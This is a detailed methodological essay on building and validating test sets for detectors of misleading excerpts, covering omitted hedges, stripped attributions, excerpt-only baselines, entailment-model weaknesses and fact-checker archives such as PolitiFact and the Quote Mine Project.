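This kind of bias would be especially damaging in a detector, which flags an excerpt only when the verdict changes. With a model that always answers Yes, or always No, the detector would never flag anything. It would have no false alarms and zero recall, yet its overall accuracy would look respectable on a test made up mostly of harmless excerpts. Taking the lower of two accuracies, recall and the share of harmless excerpts passed, would expose the problem here too.

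Wang and colleagues tested limits of scope with passages that are true but concern the wrong year, place or entity. For example, a question about California's minimum wage at the start of 2015 comes with the figure for 2016. They tried six open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters each. On questions the models could answer correctly unaided, such a passage led them to the wrong answer 29.3% of the time.

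In a separate task on 200 of the questions, the models recognised only 62.4% of the passages as out of scope, although every passage stated its scope. Even on questions where a model had judged the passage correctly, it chose the passage's wrong answer 20.3% of the time. A detector built on these models could therefore restore the missing qualifier and then fail to use it. Larger models, or models that reason before answering, might do better. The study has only 25 items on conditions in the strict sense, all in a supplement.

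### Omitting a little at a time

Real distortion may build up gradually, as each person who repeats a story drops another caveat. Imitating this process would be very useful for building test sets. Li, Jian and colleagues (2026) state in *Latent Causal Void* that earlier work has produced misinformation from real news by "controlled, incremental omission", but the work they cite uses a different method.

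*The Stepwise Deception* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulated a social network of 40 users, each played by GPT-4o-mini with its own role and personality. The users retold a true story day after day, and some added their opinions before passing it on. The same model scored how far each version had drifted in six respects, which include sentiment, certainty and the amount of new information but not omission. In one run, a true report of an attack on Donald Trump ended as the claim that nobody had attacked him. The output consists of rewritten stories, so it contains no excerpts in the sense used here.

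A generator that really did work by incremental omission would be simple to specify. It might start from "In warm water, the filter probably removes most of the lead" and delete one qualifier at a time:

1. "the filter probably removes most of the lead"
2. "the filter … removes most of the lead"
3. "the filter … removes … the lead"

Pairing each shortened version with the claim it newly supports would show how small a deletion a detector can catch, and whether several small deletions are easier to catch than one. No published generator seems to do this.

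Even a good test set made this way would cover only some of what people leave out. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) used a language model to help classify the omissions in 500 English and 500 Chinese news articles. Misinformation more often left out comparisons and the views of people with a stake in the story, while real news more often left out complexity. In Li and colleagues' study of news previews, the misleading omissions were typically local ones such as missing background. Omissions like these can run to whole paragraphs, and deleting words such as "probably" doesn't reproduce them.

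### Shortcuts and the excerpt-only baseline

Deleting words leaves traces that a detector can learn to recognise without reading the source. Removing "not" from "does not remove" leaves "does remove", an emphatic form that is uncommon in plain reports, so a detector could score well by flagging the word "does". In a field where authors usually hedge, it could flag any sentence without a hedge. If words were deleted from every misleading excerpt and from no harmless one, it could flag the short excerpts.

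The matched controls deal with length and ellipses, but they can introduce another shortcut. Suppose the source reads "The filter that the council bought probably removes lead". Deleting "that the council bought" is harmless, and the excerpt keeps "probably", so its claim is still hedged. If all the controls work like this, a detector can classify every excerpt correctly by checking whether its claim is hedged. The set therefore also needs harmless excerpts with unhedged claims, which can be made by deleting an adverb that adds little, such as "reliably" in "The filter reliably removes lead".

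*Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) shows how closely test items can be matched, in a test of whether programs pair captions with the right images. It starts with a correct description, adds one true detail, and then makes a second version by changing only that detail to a false one. The two versions share most of their words, so a program has to check the detail itself.

Evaluators can check for remaining shortcuts with an **excerpt-only baseline**, a detector that receives the excerpt and the claim but never the source. They train it on part of the test set to distinguish misleading excerpts from harmless ones, then test it on the rest. The local check, by contrast, should return "supported" for both kinds. Without the source, the baseline should do no better than chance, for example by flagging 30% of the misleading excerpts and 30% of the harmless ones. If it flags 70%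 of the misleading ones and 30% of the harmless ones, something in the excerpts or claims reveals the labels, and much of a full detector's 80% recall on the same set may come from the same clue.

One design makes success impossible for the baseline. The excerpt "The filter removes lead" can come from a source that continues "if the water is warm" or from one that continues "even if the water is cold". With the same claim in both cases, the baseline receives identical input and has to give identical answers. If every case in the test belongs to such a pair, then for any excerpt-only detector

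recall = false-alarm rate

and any difference between the two rates has to come from reading the source. The price is that someone usually has to write one of the two sources. VitaminC comes close to this design with real text, because it sets a claim against Wikipedia sentences from before and after an edit.

No study seems to have run the baseline on misleading excerpts, but Atanasova and colleagues ran a similar test. They gave their models the claims from SufficientFacts with no evidence, so the only right answer was that the evidence is insufficient. On HoVer, BERT gave some other verdict 36% of the time, RoBERTa 23% and ALBERT 14%. On FEVER and VitaminC, the rate was below 4%. After the models were trained on the extra examples, it fell below 1% on all three datasets.

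Some of the remaining errors probably came from general knowledge. With no evidence, RoBERTa still rejected the claim that *The Times* is a website. Current models contain far more general knowledge than RoBERTa, so an excerpt-only baseline built on one might identify a well-known source and fill in the rest of the sentence from its training data. Using sources published after the model was trained would reduce that risk.

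*Latent Causal Void* makes the same kind of comparison for whole articles. Its detector retrieves other outlets' reports from the previous week, has a language model describe the facts that an article lacks, and uses those descriptions to classify the article as real news or misinformation. Its F1 score was 0.786 with the retrieved reports and 0.742 without them on English articles, and 0.887 and 0.844 on Chinese articles. The labels cover fabrication as well as omission, so a detector can legitimately classify some articles from their text alone. In a test of misleading excerpts, a gap of about four points between the full detector and a baseline without context would mean that the test hardly measures use of context.

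## Test sets that present reported speech as the author's own claim

A cut can also remove the speaker from a reported claim, a fault called attribution stripping, as in the quotation about the unsafe bridge. Suppose a newspaper article contains the sentence "Campaigners claimed that the factory pollutes the river." An excerpt that begins after "that" is an exact copy, but it reads like something the reporter has established. The reporter may doubt the campaigners, refute them two paragraphs later or have no view.

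Test cases that present reported speech as the author's own claim are easier to make than cases that omit a hedge, because a reporting clause usually comes at the start or end of its sentence. Cutting the clause leaves an unbroken string, so the excerpt needs no ellipsis that would reveal the cut. These cases are harder to label, because the author's own view may appear anywhere in the source or not at all.

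### Building a case

1. Find a reporting clause, such as "Campaigners claimed that".
2. Cut it, and keep the embedded statement exactly as it stands.
3. Write a claim that either credits the statement to the author ("According to the newspaper, the factory pollutes the river") or treats it as fact ("The factory pollutes the river").
4. Read the whole source and record whether its author endorses the statement, rejects it or takes no position.
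5. Label the excerpt misleading if the author rejects the statement or takes no position. If the author endorses it, keep the case as a control.

A word list can handle much of the first step. *CREDENCE* (2026), a paper on splitting text into separate claims, includes a list of 27 words for this purpose, among them "said", "claimed", "denied" and "confirmed". *CREDENCE* acknowledges that the list lacks "lied", "recanted", "tweeted" and "posted", so a generator that relied on it would find few cases in reports about social media. Any list of verbs will also miss phrases like "according to campaigners".

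Grammar limits the second step. English often shifts the tense of reported speech, so "Campaigners said that the factory was polluting the river" yields an excerpt about the past, and the claim has to be about the past too. Some sentences, such as "The owner denied polluting the river", contain no complete statement to keep. If the source puts the speaker's words in quotation marks, the excerpt should omit the marks, because a detector could otherwise use them to recognise reported speech.

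FactBank is a good model for the fourth step. Saurí and Pustejovsky (2009), in *FactBank 1.0*, annotated 208 news documents with how factual each event is. *FactBank 1.0 Annotation Guidelines* (Saurí, 2008) divides the work into three tasks: mark the words that introduce a source, identify that source, and then judge factuality. One event can therefore have different values for the reporter and for the person quoted. Whether an excerpt is misleading depends only on the author's position, but recording the speaker's position too helps explain a detector's errors.

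### What the reporting verb commits the author to

Linguists describe such verbs by what follows from a sentence with and without "not". Ross and Pavlick (2019), in *How well do NLI models capture verb veridicality?*, list these patterns for 137 verbs. "Show that", "say that" and "claim that" are among them, but "deny that" is not, so its row here rests on ordinary usage:

| Verb before "that the factory pollutes the river" | Author's position | Author's position if "did not" precedes the verb |
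|---|---|---|
| Tests **showed** | Accepts it | Open |
| Campaigners **said** | Open | Open |
| Campaigners **claimed** | Open, often with a hint of doubt | Open |
| The owner **denied** | Open, though the owner rejects it | Open, with a hint that it may be true |

Cutting "Tests showed that" is harmless, but the other three cuts normally produce misleading excerpts. Anyone who fills in the author's position automatically can get "denied" wrong by marking the author as rejecting the statement. The owner rejects it, and the reporter only records that he did. An author who rejects a statement would show it with wording like "Campaigners wrongly claimed" or with a correction elsewhere in the article.

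Readers consider who is speaking as well as which verb reports the speech. Ross and Pavlick took sentences from an existing dataset and asked three people per sentence to rate whether the embedded statement was true, from −2 (definitely not) to 2 (definitely). People tended to accept the statement even when the verb should have left the question open. For example, one sentence reported that the GAO, a US government audit office, "has indicated that it is unwilling to compromise", and "It is unwilling to compromise" received an average rating of 1.7. That seems reasonable, since an office presumably knows its own position.

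Verb type, as defined by these patterns, explained only about 11% of the variation in people's ratings, while the individual verb explained about 72%. Evaluators should therefore report recall for each verb and shouldn't assign labels from a dictionary.

The problem is especially hard in news reports, where reporters routinely state a fact by writing something like "Police said that two people were hurt." Few editors would object to a quotation that left out "Police said that." *FactAppeal* (2025) offers a workable distinction between citing someone as evidence for a fact and merely reporting that they spoke. Its example of mere reporting is an article that quotes Elon Musk as saying, "One day Starship will land on the rusty sands of Mars." The article doesn't use his authority to establish anything. Annotators could count the author as endorsing the statement in the police case and as taking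 no position in the Musk case. They should also answer "Does the author present this as true?" rather than "Is this true?", because the second question could lead them to judge the speaker's reliability.

### Controls in which the author agrees

Without good controls, a detector could score well by flagging every excerpt that follows a reporting clause in the source. Suppose a test has 100 misleading excerpts, all of which follow reporting clauses, and 100 harmless ones, only five of which do. The detector would have perfect recall and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If all 100 harmless excerpts also followed reporting clauses, its false-alarm rate would be 100%.

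Harmless cuts of this kind are easy to find, because often the author is also the speaker, as in "We conclude that the factory pollutes the river", or the verb commits the author to the claim, as in "Tests showed that". But if every control has a verb like "showed" and every misleading case has one like "claimed", a detector can memorise the two lists of verbs. Negation breaks that pattern. Quoting only "the factory pollutes the river" from "The tests did not show that the factory pollutes the river" is misleading, even though "show" is a strong verb. Quoting the same words from "The owner did not know that the factory pollutes the river" is harmless, because the author still presents the pollution as a fact.

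As with conditions, pairing two sources gives the closest match. Both contain "Campaigners said that the factory pollutes the river", but one continues "They are right" and the other "They have yet to produce any evidence". Because the reporting clause is also identical, a detector that reads no further than this sentence does no better than the excerpt-only baseline. Whoever writes the continuations should vary the wording, or detectors can use the phrase "They are right" itself as a clue.

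### An exam option quoted as a fact

Some attributions have no reporting verb. In the study by Worledge and colleagues, GPT-4 quoted an exam question about Indian property law in which only the opening "Consider the following statements" and the question at the end showed that the source was not asserting the statements. A generator that searches for verbs like "said" would miss such cases, so a test set needs a separate category for statements that a source presents only for readers to assess.

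The statement is correct about Indian law, so the answer probably didn't mislead anyone about it. But the answer misrepresented the page, which offered the statement only as a possible answer to an exam question. Missing context may not have caused the error, because GPT-4 chose its quotations from snippets of about 1,000 characters, so the snippet it quoted from probably included at least part of the question.

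Worledge and colleagues sorted the failed citations in four kinds of answer by cause:

| How the answer was made | Citations sampled | Failures | Failures from lost context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 joined exact quotations | 1,383 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-4 condensed those quotations | 998 | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-4 answered, then software found citations | 193 | 34 | 5 |
| Google's Gemini | 244 | 28 | 1 |

Most of the other failures were passages that shared keywords with the answer without supporting it, or were less specific than the answer. Exact quotation seems to have prevented those faults without making lost context more common. The counts in the last column are too small for a reliable ranking, but they suggest that a detector for misleading excerpts covers nearly all the possible faults in an exact quotation and only a small share of those in a reworded one.

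### Attributions that are hard to find

When speakers are nested, a generator can cut the sentence in several places. "The minister said that inspectors had found that the factory pollutes the river" can become "inspectors had found that the factory pollutes the river". The excerpt still names a credible source, but the reporter has only the minister's word for what the inspectors found. Test cases should record the whole chain of speakers and which of them the cut removed. Real chains can be untidy. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found a sentence in a standard training set about a woman who was chagrined that a magazine had published an activist's column arguing that "liberal education reform has been an unmitigated failure". Quoted alone, those words could pass for the opinion of the sentence's author or of the woman.

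In free indirect speech, a writer gives someone's words or thoughts in the grammar of ordinary narration: "The owner waved the report away. The river had never been cleaner." The second sentence gives the owner's view without attributing it to the owner. An excerpt can make that view look like the writer's by copying the whole sentence, with no "he said" to delete and no trace of a cut. People have to find these cases by reading, and they will sometimes disagree about whose view a sentence expresses.

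The attribution may also be several paragraphs away from the excerpt. A reporter might write that a campaigner set out her case at a public meeting, then summarise it for half a page without naming her again. Any sentence from that summary can serve as an excerpt. The dataset should record how many words separate the excerpt from its attribution, because a detector that reads only the neighbouring sentences can't find a speaker named earlier. Dataset builders can create such cases from simpler ones by inserting more of the same speaker's argument between the attribution and the excerpt, as long as it stays clear who is speaking.

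In irony, the author is the speaker but does not mean the words. A columnist who writes "The factory pollutes the river, and no doubt it causes the tides as well" is mocking the accusation. Quoting only "The factory pollutes the river" makes the columnist appear to be making it. To detect the irony, a detector has to recognise that the second half of the sentence is absurd. In other ironic pieces, the only clue is the title or the author's known views. If readers of the whole source can't agree that it is ironic, the case belongs among the disputed ones.

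Authors also state objections in order to answer them. An environmental report might say, "It may be objected that the river was already dirty before the factory opened. Samples from that period show clean water." Quoting only the objection reverses the report's position. If the answer were instead "That is true, but the factory has made it far worse," the author would accept that the river was already dirty and dispute only what follows from it. The same excerpt would then be harmless for that claim. It would make a good control, because a detector that treats every "it may be objected" as a rejection will raise a false alarm on it. Annotators therefore need to record exactly which statement the author rejects.

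### Whether entailment models respect reporting verbs

McCoy and colleagues built HANS to test entailment models on 1,000 sentence pairs from each of 30 templates. One template pairs sentences such as "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" with "The lawyer saw the banker", which does not follow from the first. BERT, then among the best models, answered correctly in 22% of cases, and three older designs did so in 0% or 1%. On a companion template with verbs that commit the author to the claim, such as "remembered that", BERT was correct 99% of the time and the other three at least 92%.

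These pairs closely resemble the input to a detector's second check, with the embedded clause as both excerpt and claim. If the local check accepts a claim identical to its excerpt, a detector built on this version of BERT would have a recall of about 22% and a false-alarm rate of about 1%, so testing it only on harmless cases would make it seem almost perfect.

The training data probably explains much of this. In MNLI, the training set for all four models, McCoy and colleagues counted 1,004 examples in which a complete phrase or clause from a sentence followed from that sentence, and 58 in which it did not. A model could do well on such data by labeling every clause as following from the sentence that contains it. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples built like those in HANS to the training data, three of the four models, including BERT, did very well on the test.

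BERT showed the same tendency on Ross and Pavlick's sentences, which came from real text. In sentences without a "not", it nearly always answered with over 99% confidence, while people's ratings covered the whole scale. For verbs that should leave open whether the statement is true, BERT's verdict matched people's average rating, sorted into three bands, in only 21% of sentences. That group also contains verbs such as "try to" and "hope to", so the figure doesn't isolate reported speech. People also leaned towards accepting the statements, so the figure measures BERT's agreement with readers rather than how well it tracked what authors had committed themselves to.

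Training on templates can also make the problem look solved. In *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality* (2021), models trained on synthetic sentences with embedded clauses, including an LSTM, a design older than BERT, scored at least 99% on other sentences from the same set. McCoy and colleagues made the test harder by withholding some templates from training. BERT then did well on new sentences that opened with adverbs like "probably", but got none right on one type of passive sentence. A test set for attribution stripping should likewise include some verbs and sentence patterns that don't appear in any training material released with it.

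There is little direct evidence about newer models. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which verbs that leave open whether a statement is true, and adverbs that mark its source, disrupted the entailment judgements of large language models. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which such models did poorly at labelling FactBank by source. It also found, in a system of several cooperating models, that when one model reported another's mistaken claim, the automatic judge counted the mistake as the reporting model's own. A detector whose check made that error would attribute a claim to the newspaper even if the article introduced it with "Campaigners claimed that".

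### What is believed and what is true

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a test of whether models can keep someone's belief separate from the facts. In one task, a user states a belief, for example "I believe that the factory opened in 1950", and asks, "Do I believe that the factory opened in 1950?" The right answer is yes, whether or not the date is correct. The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, covers 24 models. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4% when the belief was false, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

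Both models are well behind today's best, and a user's own belief is an unusual case. The 2024 version also included questions about other people's beliefs, which are closer to a newspaper reporting what campaigners think. Accuracy was 80.7% on those questions, compared with 54.4% on the user's beliefs. The KaBLE headline figures therefore probably exaggerate how often a model would misread an attribution in a document.

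Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, looked for the cause in ten open-weight models by replacing "believe" with 18 other expressions. Average accuracy was 50 points higher for true statements than for false ones with "I vaguely remember that", but 14 points lower with "I seriously doubt that".

The models often judged whether the statement was true, which was not the question. When they checked the facts in their written reasoning, they were right about false beliefs 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% when they did not. For "believe" and three similar expressions, telling the models not to check the facts raised accuracy on false beliefs from 48.3% to 80.7%, while telling them to check lowered it to 37.2%. This suggests that the models could do the task but had misunderstood it. An instruction not to check the facts might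 also help a detector's entailment check, though Nguyen and Salim tested single statements by users rather than documents, and did not test closed models.

The same confusion in an entailment check would be costly. Suppose the check ignores the text and answers from its own knowledge:

| Statement the author only reports | Excerpt alone | Excerpt in context | Detector's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
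| True | "Supported" | "Supported" | Good citation |
| False | "Not supported" | "Not supported" | Ordinary bad citation |

Both excerpts are misleading, and the detector misses both. The exam statement about Indian property law belongs in the top row. A test set should therefore include equal numbers of true and false statements in both the misleading excerpts and the controls, and some statements about invented places that no model has information about. Evaluators should keep both verdicts for every case, since the final flag alone would not show whether a detector that missed an attribution misread the verb or never consulted the source.

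## Test cases taken from fact-checkers' archives

Manufactured cases test whether a detector notices a planned cut, but they don't reveal which cuts people make when they are careless or want to win an argument. Fact-checkers' archives contain these real cuts, and the archives are large. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) collected 20,274 checked claims from PolitiFact alone for *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*. But an archive entry is an article about whether a statement is true, so a curator has to reconstruct the excerpt, claim and source that a test case needs.

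The curator first searches for ratings such as "missing context" or "out of context", then discards entries about images, video or the choice of statistics, which can remove many of the results. Glockner and colleagues set aside 25 of the 100 false or mostly false claims they examined from PolitiFact and Snopes, another American fact-checking site, because checking them meant interpreting pictures or recognising scam pages and imposter messages.

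For each remaining entry, the curator finds the original speech or document, locates the excerpt in it and records the claim the excerpt was used to support. Annotators label the pair by the usual rule, comparing the excerpt alone with the excerpt in its full source, and mark the passage that restores the meaning. The curator also adds non-misleading quotations from the same speakers as controls. Without them, a detector could learn which speakers are usually misquoted and flag anything they said.

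### A worked case: three trees and a cancer patient

In his 1992 book *Earth in the Balance*, the American politician Al Gore discusses the Pacific yew, a rare tree that yields the cancer drug taxol. Fallacy Files' *Familiar Contextomies*, an online collection of quotations that people repeatedly use out of context, documents how Debra Saunders quoted the passage in the magazine *The Weekly Standard* in 2000. In her quotation, sacrificing a tree for a human life seems an easy choice "until one learns that three trees must be destroyed for each patient treated". She commented that choosing between trees and people "can be a hard call".

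Searching the book for the exact quotation fails because the quotation has "a tree" where the book has "the tree", omits "certain" before "forms of lung, breast, and ovarian cancer", and changes "would otherwise" to "otherwise would". These differences don't affect the argument. The curator can find the passage by approximate matching, restore the book's wording up to the point where the quotation stops, and record the correction.

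Saunders's comment provides the claim: "Gore finds it hard to choose between three trees and a patient's life." The excerpt, read alone, supports this claim.

**Marking the passage that restores the meaning.** Gore goes on to explain in the same sentence that only trees more than a hundred years old contain the drug and that very few remain. He then asks, "How important are the medical needs of future generations?" He is weighing patients today against future patients, so the excerpt is misleading. He also regrets that a unique form of life might disappear, so the claim has to be about three trees, not about whether he values yews at all.

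The question about future generations ends 44 words after the excerpt. The first 28 of these complete Gore's sentence but add only that suitable yews are scarce, which a reader could still take as concern for the trees. A detector that stops at the end of the sentence might therefore miss the case.

The same excerpt can serve as a harmless control when it supports the claim that Gore sees a difficult choice in using yews for medicine. A separate control could quote his remark that taxol offers "some promise" against certain cancers as evidence that he thought the drug promising.

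Fallacy Files prints a paragraph of the book, but annotators need the whole source to confirm the label. That means reading several hundred pages for one case, so a curator with a small budget should start with speeches and articles.

### What the ratings mean

Organisations use similar names for rather different faults. The definitions below come from *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013); *Content ratings fact-checkers use*, which Meta wrote for the independent fact-checkers who rate posts on its platforms; and the fact-checking organisations AAP FactCheck in Australia (*Verdicts*), VERA Files in the Philippines and HKBU FactCheck in Hong Kong (*Verdicts and Explanations*).

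| Organisation | Rating | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | Half True | Partly accurate, but omits important details or takes things out of context |
| PolitiFact | Mostly False | Contains some truth, but ignores critical facts that would change the impression |
| Meta | Missing context | Implies a false claim without stating it directly |
| AAP FactCheck | Misleading | Accurate in parts, with other information wrong, out of context or omitted |
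| VERA Files | Misleading | Based on truth, but twisted into another meaning |
| VERA Files | Needs context | Lacks crucial context |
| HKBU FactCheck | Misleading | Shared with false context or only in part, so that people believe something untrue |

None of these ratings isolates misleading excerpts. Meta's "Missing context" comes closest, because it expressly includes unaltered excerpts that distort the meaning of the original. But Meta excludes clips and text quotations of politicians' speech, which are a major source of cases. The rating also covers selective statistics and broadcasts in which a guest makes a false claim that the host doesn't question. The audience of such a broadcast knows who is speaking, so the attribution is intact.

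A curator who searches only for the "Missing context" rating may collect many excerpts that drop a condition but few that drop a negation. If someone edits a recording to remove "not" from "I will not do X", Meta rates the result "Altered". Meta's example of joined text excerpts under "Missing context" changes the speaker's meaning without reversing it.

PolitiFact's ratings can hide a misleading excerpt. According to Adair, its staff consider a claim together with the comments before and after it and the question that prompted it. If opponents clip a politician's accurate statement, PolitiFact could therefore rate the statement True. The curator should also search the articles' text for phrases such as "the full quote".

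The label depends on the claim, so it shouldn't pass automatically from one use of a quotation to another. Meta likewise generally doesn't add notices to posts that make a similar but not identical claim, according to its *How fact-checking works*.

The consequences of a rating might also sway a fact-checker in a borderline case. Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation* states that the company generally labels "Missing Context" posts without limiting their distribution, but it shows "Partly False" posts to fewer people.

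### Supply since 2025

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme. Context's *Meta drops fact checkers in US* reported that the company had "no immediate plans" to do the same abroad, and that it would have to give the European Commission a risk assessment before ending the programme in Europe. Older fact-checks remain useful while they stay online, but there will be fewer new American cases, which evaluators need because current models can't have read about them during training.

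Many fact-checkers add ClaimReview to their pages, a standard format that lets programs identify the claim, the person who made it and the verdict. This helps a curator find cases, but the format has no field for the passage that restores an excerpt's meaning, so the curator still has to read the article. Google announced in June 2025 that it would stop displaying ClaimReview in its search results, which gives publishers less reason to add it.

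Community Notes, the system in which volunteers on the social network X write corrections to posts, is also a decent source of candidate test cases. X publishes the notes in bulk, and volunteers can tag a post as missing important context. The tag can't serve as a label for misleading excerpts, because it could also refer to an old photograph or an unexplained statistic. A curator could select tagged notes that other volunteers rated helpful and that link to a transcript. The files identify each post by number without including its text, so the curator would then need to recover the posts that still exist.

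### PolitiFact-Hidden and TRACER

*The Missing Parts* builds a large dataset from PolitiFact's archive with little human labour. The dataset, PolitiFact-Hidden, contains 14,994 political claims, including 5,165 in the "Half-True" class. The researchers divided each PolitiFact article into evidence and the ruling that justifies the verdict, and withheld the ruling from the models they tested.

GPT-4o-mini labelled each relevant sentence of evidence as "presented" if the claim already states or implies it, and as "hidden" otherwise. On a sample of 50, the model and human judges agreed 88% of the time. The model also recorded each claim's intent, which is the conclusion people are meant to draw from it. **Critical hidden evidence** is hidden evidence that would significantly affect how plausible that conclusion is.

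One claim in the dataset is "Under the Obama economy, utility bills are higher." Bills had risen, but the claim suggests that Barack Obama's policies were to blame. The critical hidden evidence is that electricity prices had risen faster under his predecessor.

The accompanying method, TRACER, reviews the verdict of an existing fact-checking system:

1. It separates presented evidence from hidden evidence.
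2. It infers the claim's intent.
3. It lists assumptions that the intent depends on, and asks a model whether the intent would become less likely if each assumption were false.
4. It looks for hidden evidence about the assumptions that matter, and revises the verdict if this evidence undermines the intent.

The researchers added TRACER to two systems. HiSS splits a claim into parts and checks each one, while the other system has a model reason step by step through the whole claim. These are the results for the Half-True class on the 2,000 test claims:

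| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiSS | 53.7% | 37.9% | 44.4 |
| HiSS with TRACER | 55.3% | 66.8% | 60.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 45.0% | 63.8% | 52.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning with TRACER | 48.5% | 79.3% | 60.2 |

Nearly all the improvement is in recall. Even with TRACER, about half of the claims that each system called Half-True belonged to another class. Without TRACER, HiSS had much lower recall than the other system, which fits the concern that splitting a question hides omissions. But the two systems ran on different models, which could also explain the gap.

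The third step reduces false positives. When the researchers treated every assumption as equally important, HiSS's F1 on half-truths rose slightly, to 61.2, but its macro-F1, the average F1 across all three classes, fell from 65.7 to 61.7. The researchers attribute the drop to false positives.

Unlike misleading excerpts, these half-truths need not quote anyone. The claim about utility bills doesn't, so a detector that works within one source would have no quotation to expand. The sentence labels distinguish presented evidence from hidden evidence but don't mark which hidden sentences are critical, so they can't be used to check whether a system changed its verdict for the right reason.

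The classes are also a loose fit for misleading excerpts. The researchers merged PolitiFact's "Mostly True" with "Half True" but put "Mostly False" in the False class, reasoning that it reflects conflicting evidence. Yet Adair defines a Mostly False claim as one that ignores critical facts that would give a different impression, which is very close to the researchers' own definition of a half-truth. A system may therefore be marked wrong for recognising the omission in such a claim. TRACER's scores are encouraging for the general approach of restoring omitted information and judging the claim again, but they don't estimate recall on misleading excerpts.

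### How rare the label is in AVeriTeC

AVeriTeC pairs real claims from fact-checkers with evidence from the web and gives each claim one of four labels, including "Conflicting Evidence/Cherrypicking". Ullrich, Mlynář and Drchal (2024), in *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC*, describe an entry that came third in a competition on this dataset. Their prototypes still scored near zero F1 on that label. They trained a separate classifier to recognise only this class, and in one version gave the rare examples more weight, but it failed to learn the task. They attribute this to the label's rarity, as less than 7% of the training samples carry it.

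The failure is clearer from the system's macro-F1, which counts each class equally, than from its overall accuracy. With GPT-4o, the system's macro-F1 was only 0.46, although it labeled 72% of the development claims correctly.

Misleading excerpts must be even rarer in AVeriTeC than the label itself, since the label also covers claims on which honest sources disagree, and neither these nor cherry-picked claims have to involve a quotation. A random sample of fact-checked claims would therefore yield very few positives, so a curator has to search for them deliberately. The result is weaker evidence of what detectors can do, because the models date from 2024 and a classifier with hardly any examples to learn from may fail at a task it could manage with more.

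### Collections made by hand

Critics of misquotation were collecting cases long before anyone wanted to test a detector. Fallacy Files has entries for 19 people, and the typical entry contains almost everything a test case needs: the quotation, the argument people use it for, the original context and an explanation of the difference.

The entries include misleading excerpts that a generator would be unlikely to produce. John Adams, the second American president, is quoted as writing that the world would be the best possible "if there were no religion in it". In his letter, he puts that sentence in quotation marks as something he had been tempted to exclaim, and then rejects it. Antisemitic leaflets and websites quote a passage about the crucifixion as the opinion of the writer Ben Hecht, who wrote it as the words of a character in a novel.

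Each entry still needs checking. The collection describes its quotations as accurate, but one has Thomas Jefferson calling Christianity "the most perverted system that ever shone on man". He called Christian philosophy "the most sublime & benevolent, but most perverted system". The quotation changes the opening words and drops the praise, so strictly speaking it is a misquotation.

Other entries belong among the disputed cases. One covers Vice-President Dick Cheney's statement in a 2003 interview that Iraq had "reconstituted nuclear weapons". Fallacy Files argues from the rest of the interview that he meant a weapons programme, but a reader whose letter appears with the entry thinks the ambiguity was deliberate.

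TalkOrigins Archive's *The Quote Mine Project* (2003) began when a creationist posted 86 quotations from "famous evolutionists" to an online discussion group. Volunteers traced the originals and judged only six quotations to be in context and free of other faults, even by "very generous standards". Besides misleading excerpts, the other 80 included fabrications, quotations from creationists, and opinions from people without relevant expertise. The volunteers also explain that Charles Darwin is a frequent target because he liked to pose a seemingly damning question and then answer it, so quoting only the question makes him seem to concede the point.

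TalkOrigins Archive's *Original Quote Mine Project* lists 138 quotations in five collections, and its latest recorded addition is from August 2012. The fourth collection is the easiest to convert into test cases. According to TalkOrigins Archive's *The Quote Mine Project* (2004), each entry in that collection opens with the editor's impression of what creationists cite the quotation to prove, and links to at least one site that uses it. A curator can use the editor's impression as a draft of the claim and check it against the linked site.

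The drawbacks are that the quotations cover a single subject and come from few people, with Darwin and the palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge supplying a large share. Some passages seem to appear in more than one collection, so a curator should group them before dividing the cases into training and test sets. The volunteers also opposed the people who used the quotations, so although their research may be excellent, annotators with no stake in the dispute should assign the final labels.

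### Prominent cases

Fact-checkers don't choose claims at random. Adair writes that PolitiFact selects the "most newsworthy and significant" claims, and its staff ask, among other things, whether a statement leaves a misleading impression. Jim Drinkard, a former Associated Press editor quoted in the Reynolds Journalism Institute's *World of trade-offs*, expects whoever is president to be fact-checked more than anyone else. The selection has also changed over time. In Glockner and colleagues' collection, less than 10% of the claims that PolitiFact checked in 2021 were correct.

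Fact-checkers' selection of cases makes archive frequencies useless as base rates and fills a test set with famous politicians and bold distortions. The cases in business reports or student essays will be less striking. To correct for this, evaluators can limit the number of cases from any one speaker or event and add excerpts that annotators have found by checking quotations in ordinary documents. They can then report recall separately for the prominent and the ordinary cases.

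### Verdicts that leak into the evidence

A fact-check explains its verdict, so a model given the explanation can predict the verdict without examining the evidence. To measure this effect, Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Recon, Answer, Verify*, took PolitiFact articles on 2,982 claims and removed by hand every sentence of commentary or analysis that came after the claim, such as a remark that a photograph "is being mischaracterized". This shortened the texts by 17.79% on average. The tested language models' macro-F1 was on average 22% lower on the shortened versions.

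The cuts were also uneven, at about 25% of the text for false claims and 10% for true ones, so the amount of commentary alone could reveal the answer. Some of the fall in scores may instead have occurred because the researchers also removed sentences that only connected one fact to another, which left the models with more reasoning to do.

PolitiFact-Hidden removes the ruling but keeps the rest of the article, which may contain similar remarks. Evidence gathered by searching the web can also leak the verdict. Ullrich and colleagues found that AVeriTeC's evidence included PolitiFact and Factcheck.org articles about the claims being tested. Glockner and colleagues surveyed 16 datasets and found none that paired real misinformation with evidence that was both sufficient to refute the claims and free of leaks.

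For misleading excerpts, a fairly simple remedy is to give the detector the original source and never the fact-check. Copying the relevant passage from the fact-checker's article is not enough, even without the commentary, because the fact-checker has already picked out the few sentences that matter. The detector would get those sentences without searching for them, and the measured cost of reading would be far too low.

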